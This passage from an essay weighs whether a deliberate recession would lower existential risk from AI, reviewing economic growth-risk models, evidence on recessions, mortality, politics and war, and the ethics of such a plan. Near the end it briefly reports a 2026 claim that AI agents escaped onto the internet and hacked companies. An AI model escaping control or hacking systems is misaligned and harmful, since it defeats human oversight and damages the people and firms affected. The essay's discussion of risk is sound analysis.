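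ζ could well be greater than 1 for AI, because a developer who releases models in quick succession has less time to learn from the faults of one before building the next. Safety spending can partly compensate. If a society already spends on safety and responds to the extra danger by spending more, a brief speed-up lowers the total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 for the values above. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this threshold is too high in many cases, since it assumes that one safety measure protects against several experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases works this way, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

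If all the danger came from change, the safest course would be to stop permanently, because the worst inventions would then never arrive. Slowing down would only delay them.

In a revised version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner restate the conclusion in terms of the growth rate that minimizes total risk. They argue that this rate is typically positive and could easily be high. When growth is below that rate, speeding it up brings both more consumption and more safety. Slowing down would make people safer if growth is above that rate and danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Anyone hoping for slower growth would need to know whether current growth is above or below that rate, which nobody has measured.

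Popular accounts have dropped most of these conditions. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quoted the passage about experimentation but still told business executives that risk is something to outrun. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please! about the 2024 version, ended by claiming that slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all. That claim does not follow from a model in which vaccines, AI and everything else slow down together.

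Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, reached more cautious conclusions from similar ideas. In *Life and Growth* (2016), inventors can work on ordinary products or on technologies that save lives. As people grow richer, they value their lives more relative to further consumption, so a larger share of inventors should work on safety. Consumption then grows more slowly than it could, and in some cases it should stop growing. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that the rising share of spending on health is consistent with this model. It adds that growth in the model competes with safety for inventors but is not bad in itself, and that faster growth can lower the total risk by making people rich enough to switch to safety sooner.

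Jones also described a "Russian roulette" version, in which every new technology has the same small chance of killing everyone. If γ is greater than 1, people should keep inventing for a while and then stop, because eventually no further gain in consumption is worth the risk.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) applies this to AI. It assumes that using AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and that a year of life is initially worth six years of consumption. In the simplest version, people decide how long to use AI before stopping permanently. Another year of use is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, when the 1% risk of extinction offsets the 10% gain in consumption. People approach that point as they get richer, and γ determines how quickly they reach it.

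| γ | Best time to stop | Consumption by then | Total risk of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | after 40 years | 55 times higher | 33% |
| 2 | after 4.5 years | 57% higher | 4% |
| 3 | after 2.4 years | 27% higher | 2% |

Changing a technical assumption about how people value money thus lowers the acceptable risk of human extinction from one in three to one in fifty. At γ = 2, even unlimited consumption would justify a one-time risk of no more than about 14%, because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve life. Faster, please! notes an exception in Jones's work, where people might accept more risk if AI also helped them live longer. Someone who expected to live another 40 years without AI, or 80 if it went well, would break even at a 50% risk of death if all years counted equally.

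Jones asked how far people should go with AI, and speed matters little to that question. Trammell and Aschenbrenner read his models as having ζ equal to 1, so the pace of development before the stopping point does not change the total risk. A recession would not change that total unless it led people to stop earlier. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), a set of lecture slides, also lists a newer paper on how much to spend on reducing the danger. In presenting that work, Jones argued that the world underinvests in AI safety even from a selfish perspective, which is further evidence against assuming good policy.

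### Centuries in the models, years for AI

On the falling side of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's curve, the hazard eventually declines by only 0.4% a year with their numbers, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. In the 2019 forum discussion, the commenter riceissa asked why the graphs in the early draft covered hundreds of years when people worried about AI mostly think 20 to 100 years ahead. The commenter also noted that faster growth appeared to make extinction more likely over the first hundred years.

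Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) partly answer this. They write that faster growth can look harmful to the people living through it because the hazard rises sooner. But those people, or their descendants, would have gone through the same dangerous levels of technology anyway, and more slowly. The two chose some parameters to make their graph clear, so its dates are not forecasts.

This does not help much if dangerous AI is only a few years away. Aschenbrenner himself has predicted human-level AI by the late 2020s. Five years of 2% growth make a society about 10% richer, and in the model that lowers the hazard by only about 2%, even if safety spending has already begun. AI might make the economy grow ten times as fast and shrink the centuries to decades, but governments would then have to tighten safety rules ten times as fast.

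*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario in which the goals of powerful AI systems become fixed before anyone realises that rising consumption makes extinction more likely, so wealth may never lead to more safety. In one version, the yearly hazard rises linearly while consumption grows exponentially, and a catastrophe is eventually certain at any positive growth rate. But if the hazard starts at zero, doubling the growth rate makes the chance of survival fall to half about 30% sooner. In a model that counts only whether humanity ever dies out, the earlier and later dates are equally bad, though most people would prefer the later one.

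Other recent papers concentrate on the "takeoff", a short period in which AI improves very fast. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) finds that the case for safety research weakens relative to the case for serving customers as computing power grows, the reverse of the result in Jones and in Trammell and Aschenbrenner. The paper attributes this partly to its assumption that AI services are as valuable at the end of the takeoff as at the start, so people don't value extra consumption less as they consume more. The danger also ends with the takeoff, so safety research has less left to prevent as the takeoff proceeds.

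Delays on this time scale are also short. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for the date of an AI milestone when computing power grows exponentially and developers devote a fixed share of it to research. If they permanently halve that share, the milestone arrives at most one doubling time late, because the reduced budget always equals the full budget one doubling time earlier. If computing power doubles every year, the delay is at most a year. Extending the wait from 50 years to 100 would require a lasting cut in the growth rate of computing power itself.

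An extra year could still reduce the risk substantially. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models both kinds of danger over a takeoff, with a state hazard for keeping systems at a given level of capability and a "step hazard" for advancing quickly. Its baseline assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe, with the two hazards contributing equally. In the model, a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level by about 0.36. Gaining that year before the dangerous period began would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 39%, a reduction far larger than the 0.1% lost to the background danger while waiting. A year's pause during the takeoff would help less, because the state hazard continues while people wait.

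The size of the gain depends on assuming that a year of safety research produces about as much knowledge whenever it takes place, and that researchers keep working through the slump. If the slump halved their output for that year, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 56%. If they stopped work, it would stay at 75%.

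## What a contraction does to people, politics and war

The calculations so far have treated a recession as little more than a delay of a few months. But people lose their jobs in a recession, and in poor countries more children die. Some people vote differently, and a few may take up arms. If the resulting anger and violence make dangerous technology harder to control, a contraction could raise the risk it was supposed to lower.

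### Infant deaths in poor countries

*Aggregate Income Shocks and Infant Mortality in the Developing World* (Baird, Friedman and Schady, 2009) covers more than 1.7 million births in 59 developing countries. It measures income per head against its trend, which separates the effect of a bad year from the long-run tendency of richer countries to be healthier. When income per head was 1% lower, between 0.24 and 0.40 more infants died for every 1,000 born. Death rates rose more for girls than for boys.

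About 120 million babies are born in low- and middle-income countries each year. If income per head in all these countries fell 3% below trend for one year, the estimate would imply roughly 90,000 to 140,000 extra infant deaths. That is probably too high for today, because far fewer infants die now than when the surveyed mothers gave birth. An earlier version of the research, Baird, Friedman and Schady (2007), *Infant mortality over the business cycle in the developing world*, estimated that a 1% fall in income raises infant mortality by about 0.56% of its existing level. At a current rate of about 30 deaths per 1,000 births, a 3% fall in income would mean about 60,000 extra deaths.

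The effect was strongest in large contractions, perhaps because families and clinics can get through a small shock but not a big one. Baird and colleagues roughly estimated that large contractions might have caused more than a million extra deaths in the developing world since 1980.

Rich countries were once as vulnerable as poor ones. Between 1936 and 1965, a 10% fall in their incomes came with about three more infant deaths per 1,000 births and about six more maternal deaths per 100,000 births, according to *The impact of economic recession on maternal and infant mortality*. The infant figure is within the range Baird and colleagues found for poor countries. After 1966 neither link was statistically significant, probably because of better medicine and public insurance.

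Someone who believes in the four-link chain could accept all this and still favour a contraction. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average, more than a hundred times the 60,000. But a worldwide contraction would almost certainly kill infants, and it would reduce the risk of extinction only if every link held. If it raised that risk by a tenth of a point instead, it would cause eight million deaths on average. The effects on politics and war therefore matter even more to this argument than the deaths economists can count.

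### Why deaths can fall in rich countries

In rich countries, death rates often fall in recessions. Earlier work by the economist Christopher Ruhm linked a one-point rise in American unemployment to between 0.3% and 0.5% fewer deaths, according to the University of Virginia's Batten School. People had fewer fatal car crashes and heart attacks, and smoked a little less. *Deaths Rise in Good Economic Times* (Gerdtham and Ruhm, 2006) found much the same in 23 OECD countries from 1960 to 1997, where a one-point fall in unemployment came with 0.4% more deaths.

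*Lives vs. Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2024) estimated how the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 affected mortality by comparing American local labour markets that it hit to different degrees. Each additional percentage-point rise in local unemployment came with a 0.5% fall in the age-adjusted death rate. National unemployment rose by 4.6 points, which implies a 2.3% fall in the death rate, or about 55,000 fewer deaths a year. The lower death rates lasted at least ten years, though the later estimates are less precise. Of more than 300 experts surveyed for the paper, half expected the recession to have raised mortality and only 27% expected a fall.

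About three-quarters of the people who avoided death were 65 or older, and few people of that age had lost income when local jobs disappeared. They seem to have benefited mostly from other people's lost work, because factories and traffic polluted less. Cleaner air explained at least a fifth of the fall in deaths and possibly all of it. However, comparing places cannot show the effects of anything that hit the whole country at once, such as the collapse of the stock market.

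Not everyone benefits. Halliday's *Are Recessions Bad for Your Health?* found that from 1984 to 1993 a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment increased working-age men's risk of dying within the next year by 6%, but had no such effect on women or the elderly. A recession could harm men who lose their jobs while cleaner air saves more old people. That does not fully reconcile the two results, because Finkelstein and colleagues found similar percentage falls in mortality at every age.

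A depression could still raise mortality. *Economic Conditions and Mortality* (Cutler, Huang and Lleras-Muney, 2016) compared death rates with unexpected changes in output in 32 mostly European countries, using economic records that often went back to 1800. Small booms raised mortality, as Ruhm would expect, but large recessions raised it too. High government spending softened the effect of small shocks but not of large ones. Ruhm found no consistent pattern in severe crises confined to individual American states, so it is unclear how severe a recession must be before it stops lowering mortality.

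Cutler and colleagues also found that people who grew up in bad economic times died at higher rates as adults, especially if the slump came during their adolescence. The harm from even a mild recession may therefore appear decades later, after a ten-year study has ended.

### How people vote after a financial crisis

Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) studied more than 800 elections and more than 100 financial crises in 20 advanced democracies from 1870 to 2014. After a crisis, far-right parties increased their vote share by about 30% on average, so a party with 6% of the vote would rise to about 8%. According to their VoxEU summary, *The political aftermath of financial crises*, the gain came within five years of a banking crisis. The far left did not gain as much.

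Normal recessions had no similar effect, and neither did severe economic shocks that began outside the financial system. So the political damage depends on the kind of contraction. A fall in AI shares might have little effect on voters if only shareholders lost money, but a much larger one if banks had lent heavily for data centres and then failed. The collapse in Sandberg's 1996 scenario began with failing banks and insurers, the kind of crisis this evidence suggests people should fear.

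More votes for the far right would not necessarily make AI more dangerous, since some nationalist politicians distrust technology companies, though others want their country to build powerful AI first. The World Economic Forum (2015), discussing the same research, also noted that after financial crises more parties win seats and governing parties get a smaller share of the vote, which makes decisive legislation harder to pass. A government in that position might struggle to pass an AI safety law or ratify a treaty, but it might also struggle to pass a large subsidy for AI companies. Funke and colleagues did not study technology laws, so the connection to AI is conjecture.

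### Decades of slower growth

The best-known argument about growth and politics concerns long-term growth rather than recessions. In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman argued that rising living standards make people more tolerant, more generous to the poor and more committed to democracy. In his account, people judge how well they are doing by comparing themselves with their own past and with their neighbours. When most people are better off than they used to be, they mind less if others catch up. If incomes stagnate, they can compare themselves only with others, and they see other people's gains as their own losses.

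Friedman supported this with the history of the United States, Britain, France and Germany. In the United States, for example, he connected the hard times of the late nineteenth century with hostility to immigrants and the spread of racial segregation, and he connected the growth after 1945 with civil rights.

The Depression, the largest American slump, fits the thesis badly, as Friedman acknowledged. It produced the New Deal, which extended help to the old and the unemployed, while the same slump helped bring Hitler to power in Germany. The 1920s also fit badly, since the Ku Klux Klan revived and Congress shut out most immigrants from southern and eastern Europe even though the American economy grew strongly for most of the decade. The thesis is hard to test because there are few countries and many possible causes, so a historian can usually find a reason for each exception. The economist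 Joseph Stiglitz, reviewing the book, sympathised with it but argued that the kind of growth matters. If the rich receive most of the gains, average income can rise for years without most people feeling better off.

If Friedman is right, slower growth could damage the cooperation that safety depends on. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's 2013 post made this point. One wanted people to develop advanced AI in a society with high trust and little scarcity, and worried that slow growth would make everyone more bitter and cutthroat. Another expected voters in a slowdown to take more technological risks to restore growth, and to be less willing to listen to cautious dissenters or fund them. Somebody replied that people in an era of slow growth might just as easily take pessimism about technology seriously, and was told that they would more likely be disappointed in technology than afraid of it.

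There is a little data on this, though nobody in that exchange offered any. The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen reported in 2010 that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". If worry about AI follows the same pattern, a slump would reduce public pressure for safety just when companies had less money for it. But global warming is a slow danger, and AI can threaten people's jobs directly, so unemployment might make voters more interested in restraining it.

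Slower growth would also cause deaths, though these can't be estimated from Baird and colleagues' figures, which cover only short departures from trend. As rich countries grew richer, the link between bad years and infant deaths disappeared. A poor country whose growth drops by a percentage point would probably take longer to reach the point where recessions no longer kill children. It would also have less money for vaccines and clean water in ordinary years.

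### Income and civil war

It is hard to tell whether slumps cause wars, because wars also cause slumps. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, got around this by using rainfall, which affects the economy but isn't affected by fighting. Most farmers in sub-Saharan Africa have no irrigation, so a lack of rain lowers national income. They used changes in rainfall to predict economic growth in 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999, then checked whether the predicted slumps led to fighting.

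A study of African countries found that a five-point drop in growth raised the chance of civil conflict the following year by over 12 percentage points. That is a large increase, since the countries were in conflict 27% of the time. The study counted as conflict any fighting between a government and an armed group that caused at least 25 battle deaths in a year. The researchers' explanation was that young men with no other work are easier to recruit, and weak governments cannot stop them. Richer and more democratic African countries were not clearly less prone to conflict after such shocks.

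In a comment with the same main title, *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Ciccone (2011) thought the method had produced a misleading result. Rainfall tends to return to normal after an unusual year, so a sharp drop in rain may mean only that the year before was very wet. In the original data, conflict was more likely two years after high rainfall, but not significantly more likely one year after low rainfall. That makes little sense if droughts cause wars by making people poor. When Ciccone extended the data to 2009, the link between rain and conflict was no longer robust.

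Miguel and Satyanath replied in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2011), rerunning the analysis with the amount of rain instead of the yearly change. The estimated effect of a five-point drop in growth fell from about 13 points to about 9.5 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also found that rainfall stopped predicting African growth after 1999, so the later data could not show whether slumps still caused conflict. They conceded that the results did not hold for every period and dataset. The newest releases of the conflict and rainfall records differed noticeably from those they had first used.

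Other economists have used export prices instead of rain. Bazzi and Blattman (2014), in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, found that price shocks had no effect on new conflicts, even when the shocks were large and the countries were already at high risk. Rising prices did seem to make existing wars slightly shorter and less deadly. They had argued in the paper's 2011 version that errors and publication bias (journals' preference for striking results) had probably distorted the whole field.

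The question is still open, and Ciccone, the critic of 2011, has since provided evidence for the other side. *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* (Ciccone, 2025) reanalysed Bazzi and Blattman's data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007. Bazzi and Blattman had let the weight of each crop in a country's price index change as its exports changed. That can confuse the effect of prices with that of political trouble, because a country close to war may already be exporting less. With fixed weights, a typical upward shock in farm prices (one standard deviation) lowered the chance that a civil war would begin by about 30%.

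A fall in farm incomes probably does make civil war more likely in poor countries, though how much is very uncertain. A worldwide recession could also reduce conflict, since it usually lowers the price of oil, and Ciccone cites a review of many studies in which higher oil and gas prices increased conflict. All of this evidence comes from low- and middle-income countries, and rainfall would be a poor way to test the question in rich ones. Miguel's NBER summary, *Economic Shocks, Weather, and Civil War*, explains that rain affects incomes less outside sub-Saharan Africa because economies elsewhere depend much less on rain-fed farming.

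### From civil war to war between great powers

A civil war can kill hundreds of thousands of people without threatening humanity's survival. The danger that matters most here is a war between nuclear powers, which none of these studies covers. The main evidence linking economic slumps to war between great powers comes from the 1930s. The Nazi party won 2.6% of the German vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932, after the Depression had put millions out of work. Most historians count the slump among the causes of Hitler's rise, and so indirectly of the Second World War. But the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 led to no war between great powers, and two cases are too few to estimate a probability.

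Even a small increase in the background danger would matter, though. The earlier example assumed a danger of 0.1% a year, so a seven-month delay lowered the chance of survival by about 0.06 percentage points. Suppose that a depression also raised the danger to 0.15% a year for five years. That would lower the chance of survival by another 0.25 points, about four times the effect of the delay itself. Someone who put the risk from AI at 5% would then need the delay to reduce that risk to about 4.7%, instead of 4.94%, to break even. The 0.15% figure is invented, but nobody has good grounds for assuming no increase at all.

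### Military research

Kawoomba, who suggested in 2013 that a cold war could speed up military research, also argued that governments usually spend far more on research than companies like Google. That no longer describes AI well. The big cloud companies' planned capital spending for 2026 is several times the American military's entire research budget. But the argument could become more accurate again in a slump, if private money disappeared and governments paid for AI for national security reasons.

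The atomic bomb is the strongest historical example of how a contraction might speed up a dangerous technology. The Depression helped bring the Nazis to power, and the fear that Germany would build a bomb led the United States to spend about $2 billion on building one first. Without the war, physicists would probably have taken longer. If the Depression helped cause the war, it may have brought forward the most dangerous technology of the period.

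Later slumps did not have this effect. American spending on military research fell from about $80 billion in 2010 to less than $65 billion in 2013, as Congress tried to reduce the deficit and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan wound down. Russia's output fell by about 40% in the 1990s, and its weapons laboratories lost most of their funding. That slowed dangerous work in Russia, but it also left scientists who knew how to make biological weapons without regular pay. Western governments funded civilian research for these scientists, partly because they feared that other countries or terrorists would hire them.

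A contraction is therefore likely to increase military research only if it also increases rivalry between countries. If that happened with AI, the change could be worse than it looks from the numbers, because outsiders would find it harder to inspect a secret project or learn from its accidents.

### Money for safety and pressure to loosen rules

A recession probably cuts charitable funding more than it cuts commercial research. American charitable giving fell by more than a tenth, after inflation, between 2007 and 2009. Companies' research spending in the United States fell by about 3% in 2009. The comparison is rough, because safety work is a tiny part of all giving, but it supports owencb's suspicion that safety work is a luxury.

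AI safety funding is also vulnerable to downturns in technology, because many of its donors made their money there. The FTX collapse was one example. Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder of safety work, depended mostly on the fortune of a Facebook co-founder. In November 2022, after Facebook's parent company had lost more than half its market value within a year and FTX had failed, Open Philanthropy paused most new funding commitments in the area that included AI safety. America was not in a recession. If safety donors hold AI shares, a crash that slows AI also reduces the money available to prepare for it.

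Safety staff inside companies may be vulnerable too. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023 as part of 10,000 job cuts, weeks after announcing its multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. It kept other responsible AI staff, and one case does not establish a pattern, but the layoffs show that a company can cut this kind of work while spending more on AI.

Governments looking for growth sometimes loosen or delay rules. In September 2011, with American unemployment at about 9%, President Obama withdrew a stricter limit on ozone pollution, partly to reduce the burden on businesses while the economy recovered. A government in a slump might drop a safety test for AI for the same reason, especially if it expected AI to bring growth back.

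But slumps have also produced some of the strictest rules of the past century. Congress passed new laws for banks and the stock market after the crash of 1929, and again in 2010, both times regulating the industry people blamed for the crisis. Voters might demand tighter control of AI companies if an AI bust caused the next recession. If it began somewhere else, those companies could promise to help the economy recover and ask for fewer rules in return.

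## Who could slow an economy, and what happens if it half works

Most recessions are unintended. Only a few public bodies could lawfully cause one on purpose, and part of their job is to prevent recessions.

### Who has influence over total output

Central banks set short-term interest rates, and people borrow and spend less when rates are high. Finance ministries and legislatures decide how much to tax and spend. Legislatures also pass laws on trade, immigration and research, which can change trend growth.

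A rise in interest rates usually has its largest effect on output after a year or two, and most of the effect then fades. Most economists doubt that a central bank can choose a country's long-run growth rate, though some find that high rates still have some effect a decade later. Inflation tends to fall when people spend less, so a central bank trying to keep an economy depressed would have to keep monetary policy tight for years after its usual reason for doing so had gone. Congress has told the Federal Reserve to aim for maximum employment and stable prices, and if the Fed deliberately caused a long slump, it would fail to meet the first goal and probably the second.

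The Federal Reserve knowingly accepted a deep recession in the early 1980s to end high inflation. Under Paul Volcker, it let its main interest rate rise to almost 20%, and unemployment reached 10.8% in late 1982. Builders mailed blocks of wood to the Fed in protest, and members of Congress threatened its independence. The recession lasted sixteen months, and by 1984 the economy was growing by about 7% a year. Voters could at least see the point of bringing down inflation, and a central bank would find it much harder to justify a recession meant to delay a technology.

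Elected politicians have even less freedom. Greek output fell by about a quarter after 2008, partly because of spending cuts that the country's creditors demanded. Voters threw out the governing party in 2012 and again in 2015.

Slower trend growth is easier to sustain, since voters notice lost jobs but not an economy growing by 2% instead of 2.5%. Trade or building laws that slow growth can last for decades. Many politicians already support policies that hold growth back, usually to protect some group of voters. A small party might tip the balance in their favour, but they would have little use for an ally who announced that everyone should be poorer. The degrowth movement openly wants rich countries to produce less, mostly for environmental reasons, but no large country has adopted its programme.

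Private groups have no comparable influence. The United States produces roughly $30 trillion of goods and services a year, so a 3% contraction would mean losing about $900 billion, far more than donors have ever given to AI safety. If a campaign persuaded people to spend less, much of the money would go elsewhere, and the central bank could cut interest rates to offset the rest. Private citizens can lawfully vote and try to persuade officials to slow the economy, but officials have strong reasons to refuse.

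### Where the work would go

If a small country's government slowed its own economy, it would hardly affect AI. A slowdown in the United States would affect AI a great deal, but it would also spread abroad, as the slump did in 2008, because Americans buy so much from other countries. Foreign AI companies would lose some customers and investors, but they would find it easier to buy chips and to hire researchers who had lost their jobs in California.

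Cryptography offers a partial precedent. In the 1970s and 1980s the US National Security Agency tried to control research on codes, partly by limiting funding. Some of the work moved to Europe and Asia, and in the 1990s the government largely gave up trying to control the software. But cryptographers needed little equipment, so their work could move more easily than AI research that depends on huge data centres.

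The usual fear today is that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow their work, for example by training on the output of American models and copying methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could restrict its own companies' computing power and lose part of its lead, but probably not all of it.

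That analysis concerns deliberate limits on AI, but it is also useful for thinking about a recession. If a slump delayed American companies by seven months and had no effect on Chinese ones, the American lead would shrink to roughly zero. If Chinese companies slowed half as much, they would still be about three months behind. Whether a smaller lead makes the world more dangerous depends on how careful the companies in each country are and how they react when they see a rival catching up. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. The letter, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warns that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

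Work could also move into secret projects. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, argued that a ban would take AI research out of public view and give the advantage to countries or factions that ignored it. Chips would keep improving, so smaller and smaller groups could build an AI, until a lone hacker could do it. Delay would make sense only if a few extra years were worth letting the least cooperative people build the technology first.

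A contraction avoids part of this objection. A recession wouldn't give developers a reason to work in secret, and a worldwide one would slow progress in chips as well as AI. But it would favour developers who don't need private investors, and some of those are military programmes that would be secret in any case.

A slump is also hard to reverse. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which one company stops training more capable models but starts again if the others do not follow. The company can keep its staff and move them to safety work during the pause. If a government caused a recession and then found that China had not slowed down, it could cut interest rates, but it could not quickly bring back the firms that had closed.

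### The comparison of April 2001

In the argument about keeping AI at bay, Yudkowsky used some simple arithmetic to show how an attempt to avoid all risk could backfire. He imagined a choice between a certain 20% risk of catastrophe and a gamble with a 1% chance of no risk and a 99% chance of a 60% risk. The gamble gives an overall risk of

0.01 × 0% + 0.99 × 60% = 59.4%

This is almost three times as bad as accepting the 20% risk. He thought Bill Joy would still choose the gamble, because Joy treated 20% and 60% risks as equally unacceptable.

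On Yudkowsky's figures, if an attempt to block the technology succeeds with probability p, the overall risk is (1 − p) × 60%. The attempt is worth making only if that risk is below 20%, which requires p to be more than two-thirds.

The figures were only an illustration. That June, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky compared the same 20% risk with a gamble that had a 95% chance of a 90% risk and a 5% chance of no risk. The gamble's overall risk is 85.5%, and a block would have to work about 78% of the time to bring that down to 20%. The result depends most on how much a failed attempt raises the risk. Yudkowsky assumed that the risk would triple, because rogue factions would build the technology in secret.

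What success achieves also matters. In his example, success removes the risk completely, whereas a recession could at best postpone AI and perhaps make it somewhat safer. The table shows how likely success must be for an attempt to be worthwhile, given a starting risk of 20% in every case.

| Risk if the attempt fails | Success removes the risk | Success halves the risk | Success cuts it from 20% to 19% |
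| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 67% | 80% | 98% |
| 40% | 50% | 67% | 95% |
| 30% | 33% | 50% | 91% |
| 22% | 9% | 17% | 67% |

The last column is probably the most realistic for a recession. Even if failure raised the risk by only two percentage points, through a war or a loss of safety funding, the attempt would have to succeed two times in three.

This still favors Yudkowsky's argument too much, because it treats every attempt as either a complete success or a failure that makes things worse. A block that held for ten years and then collapsed might leave people better prepared than no block. If even the bad outcomes were slightly safer than doing nothing, the attempt would reduce the risk of catastrophe whatever its chance of success.

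His 20% also assumed that somebody would build AI fairly safely if nobody interfered. In 2001 he still thought it safer to build Friendly AI before nanotechnology arrived, and that there was little time. According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he predicted in 1999 that a nanotechnology catastrophe would happen between 2003 and 2015, with a chance of human extinction above 70%. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, quotes another version, in which nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". No such catastrophe happened, so waiting was much less dangerous than he had expected.

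A similar dispute broke out in 2026 over whether AI companies should stop on their own. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who rejects the argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Scott Alexander feared that pressing companies to stop would leave the world worse off if no global pause followed, because those most worried about safety would have dropped out. Like Yudkowsky's position, Alexander's depends on how bad things would be after a failed attempt compared with never trying.

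### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky no longer holds the view that led him to oppose delay in 2001. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he looked back critically on his younger self. He wrote that he did not say "Stop" even after noticing the problem of making an AI friendly, mostly because he wanted to be able to say he was ready to start coding. He may also have been reluctant to slow what he saw as progress towards the Singularity.

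For some time, Yudkowsky still preferred building AI to blocking it. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. By 2013, Yudkowsky thought slower economic growth was probably good news. He wrote, half-jokingly, that he should look for investments that would do well in an endless recession, since humanity was more likely to survive in such a world.

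Later he lost hope that safety work would succeed in time. On 1 April 2022 he published a post, presented as an April Fool's joke, that announced a strategy of "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes its opening, in which he says humanity obviously won't solve the problem of making AI safe. In 2023 he called for a global shutdown of advanced AI development in a *TIME* essay (cited in Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*). He and Nate Soares then wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that AI companies do not understand what they are building. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that they consider the work closer to alchemy than to science.

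Yudkowsky was still campaigning a year after the book came out. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) pointed to incidents that summer in which AI agents had escaped onto the internet and hacked companies.

This change reverses the result of his old arithmetic. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a September 2025 New York Times profile, begins with Yudkowsky telling a reporter that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him. A risk that high cannot triple. Even if a failed block made disaster certain, a 1% chance of avoiding it would bring the risk down to 99%. His later figure therefore favours the desperate gamble he criticised Joy for in 2001, though this reasoning doesn't apply to somebody who still thinks the risk is 20%.

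His present demand is to stop AI itself, and his pessimism gives much less support to a recession, which would delay AI by months.

### What people would be doing to one another

A deliberate slump would harm people who never agreed to it. Workers would lose their jobs, and evidence from poor countries suggests that some infants would die. Democracies do adopt policies that harm people who voted against them, and Volcker's recession is an example. But he acted openly, on a mandate from Congress, and even so, high American interest rates helped bring on the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, which harmed people who had no vote in the matter.

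AI companies also expose people to a danger without asking them. That is a good reason to restrain the companies, but a poor one for putting a waiter in Lisbon out of work. Mowshowitz argues on moral grounds that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop. He is asking them to give up their own dangerous work, whereas a planned recession would harm people who have nothing to do with AI. A rule against doing serious harm to others would count against both the dangerous work and the recession.

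Anyone who planned a slump would also have to decide whether to admit it. If officials announced the aim, voters would probably replace them before the slump had lasted long enough to matter. If officials claimed to be fighting inflation or debt instead, they would be deceiving the people they were hurting, and a central bank that did this would be breaking the law that sets its goals.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky made a more general objection, which he aimed at regulation. He wrote that asking for power over others because you have a bright idea tends to fail as soon as somebody else does the same. A person who believes that stagnation leads to war, or that AI will soon cure cancer, could claim an equal right to force growth on everyone.

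Deception could also destroy trust in people who warn about AI. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls that many on the American left long distrusted AI safety advocates because they saw them as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the AI companies. She thinks this has only recently changed. President Trump has called the talk of slowing down a conspiracy. If advocates had secretly tried to cause a recession, he would have been partly right, and people might dismiss the next warning even if it were true.

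A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, can reply that extinction outweighs all of this. Cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average, which far outweighs some 60,000 infant deaths. The difference is much larger if future generations count. On this view, someone who refuses to cause the smaller harm is putting their own conscience ahead of everyone else's lives.

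The reply is much weaker if the slump might raise the risk. Suppose that it either lowers or raises the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Counting only those infants and people alive today, the slump then does more good than harm if the chance that it lowers the risk is above about 50.4%. Nobody can tell 50.4% from 49.6% with the evidence available on recessions and AI, though a consequentialist might be encouraged that the odds need to be only slightly better than even. The slump would almost certainly kill infants, and these deaths might achieve nothing, since it is unclear whether the slump would lower or raise the risk of extinction.

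The people most likely to act would also tend to be the most optimistic about the results. If twenty groups estimated the effect of a slump and any one of them could start it, the group with the most optimistic estimate would go first, even if the other nineteen thought it would do harm. Nick Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. A consequentialist who takes it seriously has a reason to want far more than slight confidence that a slump would help, and to want other people to agree, before doing something so harmful.

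## Slowing AI directly instead of slowing the economy

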